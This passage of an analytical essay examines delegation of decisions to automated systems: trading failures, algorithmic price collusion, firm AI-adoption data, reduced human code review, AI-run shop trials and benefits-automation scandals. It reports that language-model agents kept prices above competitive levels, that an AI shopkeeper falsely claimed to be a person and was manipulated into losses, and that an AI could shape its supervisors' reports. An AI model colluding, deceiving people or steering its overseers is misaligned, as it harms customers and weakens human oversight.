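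Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began malfunctioning in the same way.

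Knight's trading software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm lost over $460 million and merged with a rival within a year.

Knight's staff had full authority to disconnect the system, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no procedure for deciding when to shut it down. A second technician checking the servers might have prevented the loss at almost no cost. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms have commercial reasons to keep their systems under control, though Knight learned this too late to benefit. Knight's owners didn't bear the whole cost, because other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

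### Pausing the market, or taking away the reward for speed

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The best-known success is the five-second pause in the E-mini. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to understand a crash, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and letting buy orders collect.

Pauses in trading individual shares worked less well that day because nobody had coordinated them. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, says the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other companies. Orders then moved to other venues that may have had fewer buyers, and Accenture fell to one cent a share. Within two weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares.

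Circuit breakers have had mixed results since 2010. A market-wide breaker stopped American share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without a repeat of the 2010 crash. On 24 August 2015, however, exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and some of those halts made it harder for traders to value related funds. A pause gives people time to think, but the prospect of one may also make them sell sooner. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors had apparently rushed to sell before it could lock them in.

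*Frequent batch auctions* reduce the reward for speed instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Even then, the fast firms have to outbid one another. In the earlier example, they would push the price from £100.01 towards £100.10, and the market maker would avoid most of its loss.

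Aquilina and colleagues calculate that a design like this would cut trading costs by 17%. Budish and colleagues also expect fewer small flash crashes. Both are predictions, because few exchanges have tried the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

Budish suggests that exchanges don't adopt batch auctions voluntarily because they would lose the income they earn from speed. American stock exchanges make over $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. An exchange that switched would win business at first, but its rivals would then copy it, and all of them would lose that income. In his model, the exchanges can therefore all keep the present design at investors' expense, much as participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate. Budish thinks a regulator might need to push only one exchange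 to move first.

Batch auctions would stop firms from spending money to trade faster than their rivals, but they wouldn't return any decisions to people, since a tenth of a second between auctions is still too short for a human trader.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Retail pricing software can harm customers by reducing competition between sellers. Two petrol stations on the same road would earn more if both charged high prices, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. If each learns that a price cut only provokes a matching cut, both may keep prices high without discussing it. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

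Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Hadfield and Koh cite the study as real-world evidence that algorithms can collude. German stations have to report every price change, but no public record shows which stations use pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices far more often and respond to rivals' changes much faster. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to isolate the software's effect.

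Stations without a nearby competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting pricing software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did, according to the study's 2020 version. The rise took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some.

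The two lenders both earned less once both had automated, but the two stations both earned a higher margin on each litre, at drivers' expense. The unchanged margins of stations that adopted alone also give little sign that stations adopted out of fear of a faster rival, though margins don't show how many customers each station gained or lost.

### Language models that set prices and quantities

Earlier pricing programs learned by trial and error in one market. A language model can start with some knowledge of how markets work, so it might learn more quickly to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues found that language models keep prices above the competitive level in simulations, and that the wording of their instructions affects how far above.

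Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested AI models that choose how much to produce in a market where the price falls as total output rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price is 120 minus the total output of two firms, and that production costs nothing. If each firm produces 30 units, the price is 60 and each earns 1,800. But either firm can earn more by raising its output to 45. The price then falls to 45, and that firm earns 2,025 while the other earns 1,350. When each firm keeps choosing the best output given what the other is producing, both end up at 40 units. The price is then 40 and each earns 1,600. This outcome is the competitive benchmark.

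The models received data on their own past choices, total output, the price and their profits, but not the formula that set the price. They also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. When they played against one another, they produced less than the benchmark output and kept the price above the benchmark price. In the most extreme case, the price was at least double the benchmark.

Incompetence probably doesn't explain the high prices, because the same models made nearly optimal investment decisions and chose close to the best option against opponents that followed fixed or simple strategies. In markets with several firms, models running large and medium-sized firms cut output, while those running small firms often didn't. When the researchers forced the few largest firms to choose their best output given what the others had done, prices fell back to the benchmark. A real regulator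 would have to know a firm's costs and customers well to enforce such a rule. The experiments used models from the time of GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently.

One seller who sets prices by hand might also bring prices down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer and AI agents hold the price at any level they like, up to a maximum of 1. One seller with no more than typical profits then switches to a simple manual strategy that, over time, does about as well as the best fixed price would have. After the switch, the average price with *N* sellers can be no higher than (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, which for ten sellers is about a third of the maximum. If five sellers switch, the limit is about 9% of the maximum, however many sellers there are.

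The result offers customers less protection than it seems to. In the model, no seller gains noticeably by giving up its AI agent, so a seller would need another reason to do so, such as distrust of the software or pressure from a regulator. Even then, prices can stay high if the agents can recognise who has switched and adapt. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI, although in one experiment, markets that mixed people and algorithms had lower prices than markets with people alone.

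### Shared rent-setting software in American law

American competition law mainly forbids *agreements* to fix prices. If two programs independently learn not to undercut each other, there may be no agreement to punish. Prosecutors have an easier case when rivals give private data to the same software company and follow its advice.

The US Department of Justice sued one such company, RealPage, in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data on rents and leases to recommend rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' private data to recommend current rents. Any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old, and it would have to change features that held rents up or aligned them between competitors. A court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. RealPage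 didn't admit wrongdoing, and landlords could keep using the software.

New York and California also passed laws in 2025. New York's law bans landlords from using software that coordinates their rents. California's covers pricing software in any industry, but only where firms use it as part of an agreement or force others to follow its prices. That year, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same pricing software, because the hotels hadn't agreed with one another to use it and the software didn't pool their confidential data. These rules restrict the sharing of data and coordination through a common supplier. They would do little about two petrol stations whose separate programs have learned not to undercut each other.

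### What people still decide

In both markets, people deliberately left individual orders and prices to software but kept the decisions about goals and limits. The fund's managers chose to sell 75,000 contracts, station owners aim for profit, and exchanges decide when trading must stop. People can also reverse some results, as the exchanges did when they cancelled the trades made at absurd prices.

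They also lost some influence they hadn't meant to give up. The traders who went back to manual work in 2010 could no longer cover the whole market, so switching off the software meant leaving most of their shares without a buyer. Knight's staff could have shut the router down at any moment but took 45 minutes to stop it. Petrol station owners could always lower their own prices, but margins rose without any owner having to decide that drivers should pay more. The increase came from two programs reacting to each other, and each owner controlled only one of them.

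These markets may make delegation look safer than it would be elsewhere. Share trades pass through a limited number of exchanges, which can halt all trading at once and cancel a bad trade the same evening. No one can do that for companies that use general-purpose AI agents to hire, buy and negotiate, or for Critch's production web, where automated firms trade directly with one another. A borrower wrongly refused a loan may have lost the house by the time anyone notices the mistake. Trading programs also can't persuade their supervisors to raise a limit, whereas a language model might write the report its supervisors rely on.

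Broader abilities could also make some failures less likely. Knight's software couldn't detect that 4 million trades were an absurd response to 212 orders, and the firm's staff ignored 97 e-mails. A current AI system could have read all of them before the market opened and warned someone. It would still have needed the authority to stop the trading, or a person to act on its warning in time.

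## Company data on AI use and on firms that do not adopt it

Trading and pricing programs each took over one narrow kind of decision. Companies now use AI for much more varied work, and their data can show whether the two lenders' story happens in practice. The story holds only if firms that don't automate lose business to firms that do, fear of that loss is a reason to automate, and firms are handing over decisions as well as tasks.

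### French factories that bought robots, and their rivals

The clearest evidence that automation hurts a firm's rivals comes from industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) grew about 20% more than that of similar firms, and their employees' total hours grew 10.9% more. Looking only at the firms that bought robots could suggest that robots create jobs.

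To measure how robot adoption affected competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms in the same main industry that faced different numbers of robot-using rivals because they sold different mixes of products. A firm's working hours fell by 2.5% when robot adoption among its competitors was 10 percentage points higher. Its value added fell by 2.1%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Across whole industries, the rivals' job losses outweighed the robot buyers' gains. In the conference draft, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption was associated with a 1.6% fall in an industry's employment. The fall is 3.2% in Robohub's account of the study.

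This looks much like borrowers leaving Lender A for Lender B. However, the researchers point out that firms that were about to grow may have been more likely to buy robots, in which case their rivals might have shrunk anyway. The study measures jobs and output rather than profits, so it can't show over-automation. Robots also take over tasks such as welding car doors, while people still decide which cars to build.

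### Whether firms without AI are losing ground

Studies mostly agree that firms that adopt AI grow faster. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) inferred American firms' AI investment from the skills listed on their employees' CVs. According to the review, firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and most of the growth was among larger firms. French firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020 also had higher sales and employment, though the effect was slightly negative for AI used in administration.

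Those firms used AI that predated ChatGPT. More recently, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1 to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had built it deeply into their business processes were about 6% more profitable. The share of firms with deep adoption grew from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. So a company that held back in those years would have been more profitable than most companies that had just started, but less profitable than the small group of deep adopters. If firms have to go through the less profitable early stage to reach deep adoption, late starters could find it hard to catch up. But profitable firms may also find it easier to pay for deep adoption.

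Simple comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't tend to exaggerate the advantage of using it. The National Center for the Middle Market reports that mid-sized American firms using AI grew by 12.9% in a year, while those not using it grew by 5.8%. But Forkast, describing a study of firms' AI adoption, notes that heavy adopters are typically larger, employ many engineers, have venture capital backing and grow faster than their peers. Firms that used AI only lightly had no statistically significant change in headcount.

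The bigger problem is that, unlike the French robot study, none of these studies measures what happened to the rivals. If AI users grow by 13% and other firms by 6%, the AI users may have taken customers from the others, or may have found new customers without affecting the others. Some of the rivals that lost customers may also be abroad, so a study of one country would leave them out. CITP's *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics* finds that larger firms use AI mainly to raise their international sales, while smaller ones benefit more at home.

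Economy-wide figures also don't show whether AI firms grow at other firms' expense. The San Francisco Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) examines 30 years of AI patents and finds that firms with AI patents grow faster than firms with other patents, and that their market value rises by an average of $71 million after the patent. It finds no visible effect on the economy as a whole. This could mean that AI firms grew only at others' expense, but it could also mean that too few firms used AI to affect the whole economy, which is the explanation the San Francisco Fed prefers.

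In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the previous three years. The executives forecast that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found productivity gains that varied by sector. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. If AI were already ruining firms that don't adopt it, I would expect these surveys to show larger effects. But the questions were about the effects of a firm's own AI, so a firm that is losing customers to a rival's AI might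 well report no effect.

### Little evidence on why firms adopt

Showing that competition *causes* adoption is even harder. The large executive surveys mainly measure how much firms use AI and what it changes, so they give little evidence about why firms adopt it. In other data, the most consistent finding is that big firms are more likely to adopt. In France, 57% of manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 0.1% of those with ten or fewer. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) estimates which public companies adopted the business version of ChatGPT, and its figures imply that doubling a company's workforce raised its chance of adopting in a given year by roughly 1 to 1.6 percentage points. A big firm can spread the cost of new technology over more sales, which would give it a reason to adopt even without a rival.

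Those estimates compare companies within the same industry and year, so they can't show whether more competitive industries adopt faster. Evidence that firms adopt soon after their competitors wouldn't be enough either. Two lenders might buy the same software in the same month because it had just become good enough for both, and this would look exactly like one copying the other. Something similar may have happened in the French robot data, where adoption was about 50% higher in industries where robots had also spread more in other European countries, presumably because robots suited those industries.

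There is better evidence that managers push their staff to use AI. Shopify told all its employees it expected them to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Executives' fear of falling behind could explain these orders, but so could a desire to cut costs, which even a monopoly might have. Adoption can also start with workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of US Census Bureau data, finds that workers sometimes use AI at firms that haven't adopted it.

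Investors may be adding some pressure to adopt AI, at least for technology companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that financial markets seem to reward deep adoption more readily in the technology sector than elsewhere. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to under 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. Block's share price jumped on the news, which other chief executives presumably noticed. But investors often welcome large job cuts whatever the reason, and one company's share price is weak evidence about what drives adoption across an economy.

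### What firms hand over

The Census Bureau's survey found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function. Fortune reported that the share of firms had risen to about a quarter by December 2026. Yotzov and colleagues found a much higher share, about 70%, probably because surveys define AI use differently and because the United States has many tiny firms that barely appear in surveys of executives.

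Both surveys suggest that most of this use is shallow. Of the firms in the Census survey that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing. Workers used it mainly to write, analyse documents and look things up, and people still decided what to do with the results. Top executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter of them didn't use it at all, so they can't have consulted it on most of their decisions.

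AI developers can see more directly how customers use their products. When Anthropic classified samples of its traffic in September 2025, it found that customers gave the AI a task to complete in 77% of business use through its programming interface, compared with about half of conversations in its chat app. The 77% figure is over a year old, and it counts tasks without showing whether the AI made any decisions. A program that writes a lender's refusal letters and one that chooses whom to refuse would both count as automation.

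### Twice the code and fewer people reading it

Software companies keep unusually good records of decisions to accept or reject changes to their code. A developer proposes a change by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

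| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much human review pull requests received. The number per developer that no other person looked at rose from about two a month to about 14 by April 2026. The number on which a human reviewer wrote something rose only from about eight to about nine, so people did about as much visible reviewing per developer as before, even though there was far more to review.

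In both periods, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading and others may have been nominal oversight, but the records don't show which. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no person reviewing them. This fully delegated to AI some decisions that a colleague used to make.

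The company's reviewers ran out of time as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company doesn't seem to have concluded that AI reviews code better than people do. In the economic models, a firm stops checking when checking no longer pays. Here, delegating the writing to AI led the company to delegate the checking too, and its own management set the deadline.

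He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid or in the rate of follow-up fixes. That might mean much of the lost human review had been worth little. But these measures miss security holes and code that nobody understands well enough to change, which can take years to surface. The researchers also can't say how much of the doubling AI caused. Their main estimate is that developers who used AI became 1.46 times as productive by this measure, and the rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time. They expect the gain to be smaller at most firms, because this one had many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

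Human review of public code has fallen among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines over 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI involvement, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. For the group the paper calls fleet operators, human review was about 50% in early 2024, already lower than for other contributors before agents were in use, and it has since fallen below 30%.

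Faster coding also puts less pressure on rivals than the increase in code would imply. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Because customers choose between finished products, a software firm whose rival writes nearly three times as much code may find that the rival has only slightly more to sell. The firm may therefore have more time to decide than its managers think.

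### Fewer managers, or managers with different work

Some companies say they are removing the people who used to make decisions. Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey have been cutting layers of management and using AI agents for routine work, according to *AI is already taking over managers' busywork* (Nolan, 2025). Block made much deeper cuts, which Dorsey presented as a move to smaller and flatter teams. In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 38% expected AI to leave their organisations with fewer middle managers, while only 4% expected cuts in the most senior roles (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*).

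None of this shows that AI now makes the managers' decisions. When a company removes a layer of management, those decisions can move to a director, the team or software, and headcounts look the same in each case. The reasons companies give for job cuts are also unreliable. Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019, so it might have cut jobs even without AI. The economist Ara Kharazian, quoted by Forkast, advises readers to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI.

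Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, argues that firms should deliberately remove people from more decisions, though not from all of them. In an excerpt from his book, which MIT Sloan published as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday". His argument applies the two lenders' story to management. The company data so far neither confirm nor refute his prediction.

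The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, expects as much automation but a larger role for managers. At a conference in 2025, he argued that AI agents will replace employees as a company's basic unit and that managers will coordinate groups of agents working around the clock, according to *AI agents are set to become a company's basic unit* (GMT Eight, 2025). In *AI agents need middle managers too* (2026), Lee argues that much of managers' work has been moving and reconciling information within the company, and that their roles must change once AI can do this at little cost. He also expects large job losses. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he called his earlier forecast that AI would take 40% of jobs very conservative.

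Cheek and Lee differ mainly about who decides. In Cheek's company, AI makes the decisions and people don't interfere. In Lee's, agents do nearly all the work but a manager still directs them. Evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied slightly supports Lee. Managers there produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, the largest rise of any group, apparently because those who had written little code started coding again. But the company also let AI approve changes without a person, as Cheek would recommend.

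Lee's arrangement keeps people in charge only if managers can tell when an agent is steering them. Xiankun Wu, founder of the AI company Kuse, told a conference in December 2026 that he had believed he was in charge, then realised that AI's "cognitive influence" had been everywhere (Ganglani, 2026, *'I thought I was in control'*). Wu's formal authority over his company presumably never changed. This is one founder's impression, but surveys of adoption and headcount would miss this kind of loss of control.

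### Shops where AI makes the business decisions

A few experiments have let an AI system make business decisions. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran *Project Vend*, in which a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose what to stock, set the prices, ordered from suppliers and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the restocking. At one point it claimed to be a person who could deliver goods wearing a blazer and tie. The shop lost money. Staff talked the AI into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

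Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and it mostly stopped losing money. The AI chief executive seems to have helped less than the better tools and procedures, because it usually approved the generous treatment of customers it was supposed to prevent. When the Wall Street Journal hosted a similar machine, its journalists persuaded the AI to give away goods, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars.

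These trials used models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would run a shop. They are more useful for showing what goes wrong when AI makes the final decision. The shop's losses came largely from customers who had learned how to influence the AI's decisions, which a static test of accuracy wouldn't reveal. A lender whose AI system talked with applicants would face the same problem, and its applicants would have far more to gain than the shop's customers did. The shops also had no significant competitors, so the trials can't show whether an AI-run shop would drive a human shopkeeper out of business.

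### The firms that build AI

AI developers are probably the most automated firms, because they can use their own products before anyone else and have staff who know how to use them. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other developers are included.

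Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' daily work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, then raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up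 of about 12 times.

If these figures are anywhere near right, most of the research work at Anthropic already happens without any employee following it step by step. They don't show that AI chooses which research to do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) His forecast implies that people still lead the research now. But someone who directs ten times as much work has a tenth of the time to think about each part, much like the code reviewers who have more and more pull requests to check.

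The assessment also offers a rare look at how competition affects a firm's behaviour. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before publication, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company might do this to protect its lead, but it might also do it because it thinks AI is advancing too fast everywhere, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development.

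Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what a company chooses to disclose about its own automation, and companies can misjudge it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could make that judgment only because its staff had seen internal data, and hardly any other company gives outsiders such close access.

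## Case records of automated decisions in public administration

Several benefits offices automated decisions early and on a large scale, even though they have no customers to lose. This suggests that fear of rivals is not the main reason organizations hand over decisions. In three cases, the results were so bad that official investigators later reconstructed what had happened from internal records of a kind that researchers who study firms rarely see. These cases show how automation goes wrong in government, but they are a biased sample and can't show how often it does, because programs that work correctly don't prompt inquiries.

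### A year's pay divided by 26

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers tell the tax office only what they paid over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period. If the average was more than a claimant could earn without losing benefit, the department treated part of her benefit as overpaid.

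Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The program therefore counts A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and she gets a bill.

For years, the department had compared tax records with benefit files only to find cases to review. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), officers used to read the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies, contact each claimant and, if necessary, ask her employer for details. Robodebt removed those steps. A letter told the claimant to explain the discrepancy online, and the department deliberately omitted its compliance team's phone number. If she didn't reply, the program used her averaged income.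 In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts within four months of Robodebt's full launch in September 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised the government that an income average couldn't prove a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000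 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

### The Dutch office that had to run like a machine

The Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out suspicious applications for the childcare allowance it pays to parents, but staff still examined those applications by hand. The authority greatly increased its checks after a widely reported fraud in 2013. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, and one of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection agency later found the use of this indicator discriminatory.

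The model chose whom to check, but most of the financial damage came from a rule that any error, such as a missing signature, meant repaying the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share would owe all €12,000. If staff also decided that she had shown malice or gross negligence, she had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, in this example €500 each. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that the authority applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified, by present-day criteria, in 94% of cases. In 2016, an official proposed applying the label without any check to everyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear a queue of 7,000 requests for easier terms. The inquiry couldn't establish whether the authority did so.

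The law didn't require this severity. In 2009, the state's lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error. The authority chose the strictest reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it. Parliament had also considered and dropped a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. Opponents of the clause effectively argued that an office making so many payments should work like a machine.

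An internal adviser recommended compensation in March 2017, but managers rejected it. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, the court reversed its position in October 2019, and the government ended the rule that December. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2021). By then, social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024).

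Nobody knows exactly how many parents the authority wronged. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that at least 20,000 of them weren't victims. Officials had a register of warning letters that could have separated the victims from the others. According to the insiders, ministers blocked its use because they feared looking unfair to parents again.

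### A fraud detector that accused people on its own

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, instead of staff, to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The system looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire about them. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 account of the case, a late reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud and a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a fault in importing data, the system often accused people without the information it needed.

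Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state re-examined some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It then began reviewing about 28,000 others, and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 2018, IEEE Spectrum published fuller figures that separate cases by who decided them. Software alone made 40,195 findings, of which 85% were wrong, and staff played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations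 of fraud.

Judges were the first to see the problem with the automated fraud findings at Michigan's unemployment agency, and they upheld the findings in only 8% of appeals. Many of the accused never appealed. The state auditor found that they missed the deadline because the agency hadn't properly notified them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In autumn 2015, the agency promised to have employees double-check the system's findings. Lawsuits, audits and pressure from a member of Congress then led to wider reviews and refunds.

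### Why agencies without rivals automated

All three agencies were under financial pressure. The Australian government had won an election promising to control the budget, and it expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Dutch coalition of 2010 planned large cuts at the tax authority. In Michigan, claims had surged during the recession, and Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that an audit blamed mistakes and missed fraud for a $260 million loss. A finance ministry can apparently put about as much pressure on an agency as a competitor puts on a lender.

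Politicians also wanted to look tough on fraud. Australia's social services minister promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the Royal Commission found very little welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, members of parliament and journalists pushed for harsher treatment, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024). None of these accounts cites competition with other countries as a reason. They fit the two motives that don't depend on having a rival, saving money and tightening control.

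The way the Dutch benefits office counted savings made matters worse. From 2013, it received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup the money by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A reclaimed allowance counted towards that target whether or not the parent had done anything wrong.

Some of the savings expected from Australia's Robodebt scheme did not exist. Officers had already been reviewing the 20,000 largest discrepancies each year, which probably contained most of the money worth recovering. The plan covered 866,857 cases from three years, about 14 times the old rate, and assumed that the smaller discrepancies would also be worth pursuing. The online system then worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost at A$565 million, before the latest settlement.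 A firm with losses on that scale might have run out of money, as Knight Capital nearly did within an hour, but the department could continue for years because the refunds came out of later budgets.

These programs were much simpler than current AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A language model that read the student's file might well notice that she had lost her job in December. The three cases therefore show what happens when an agency removes the power to make exceptions, but they are weak evidence of how accurately a capable AI system would decide. Greater ability wouldn't correct a bad target, however, and an AI system told to recover €25 million might find more convincing reasons to reclaim it.

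### Officials who can bend a rule

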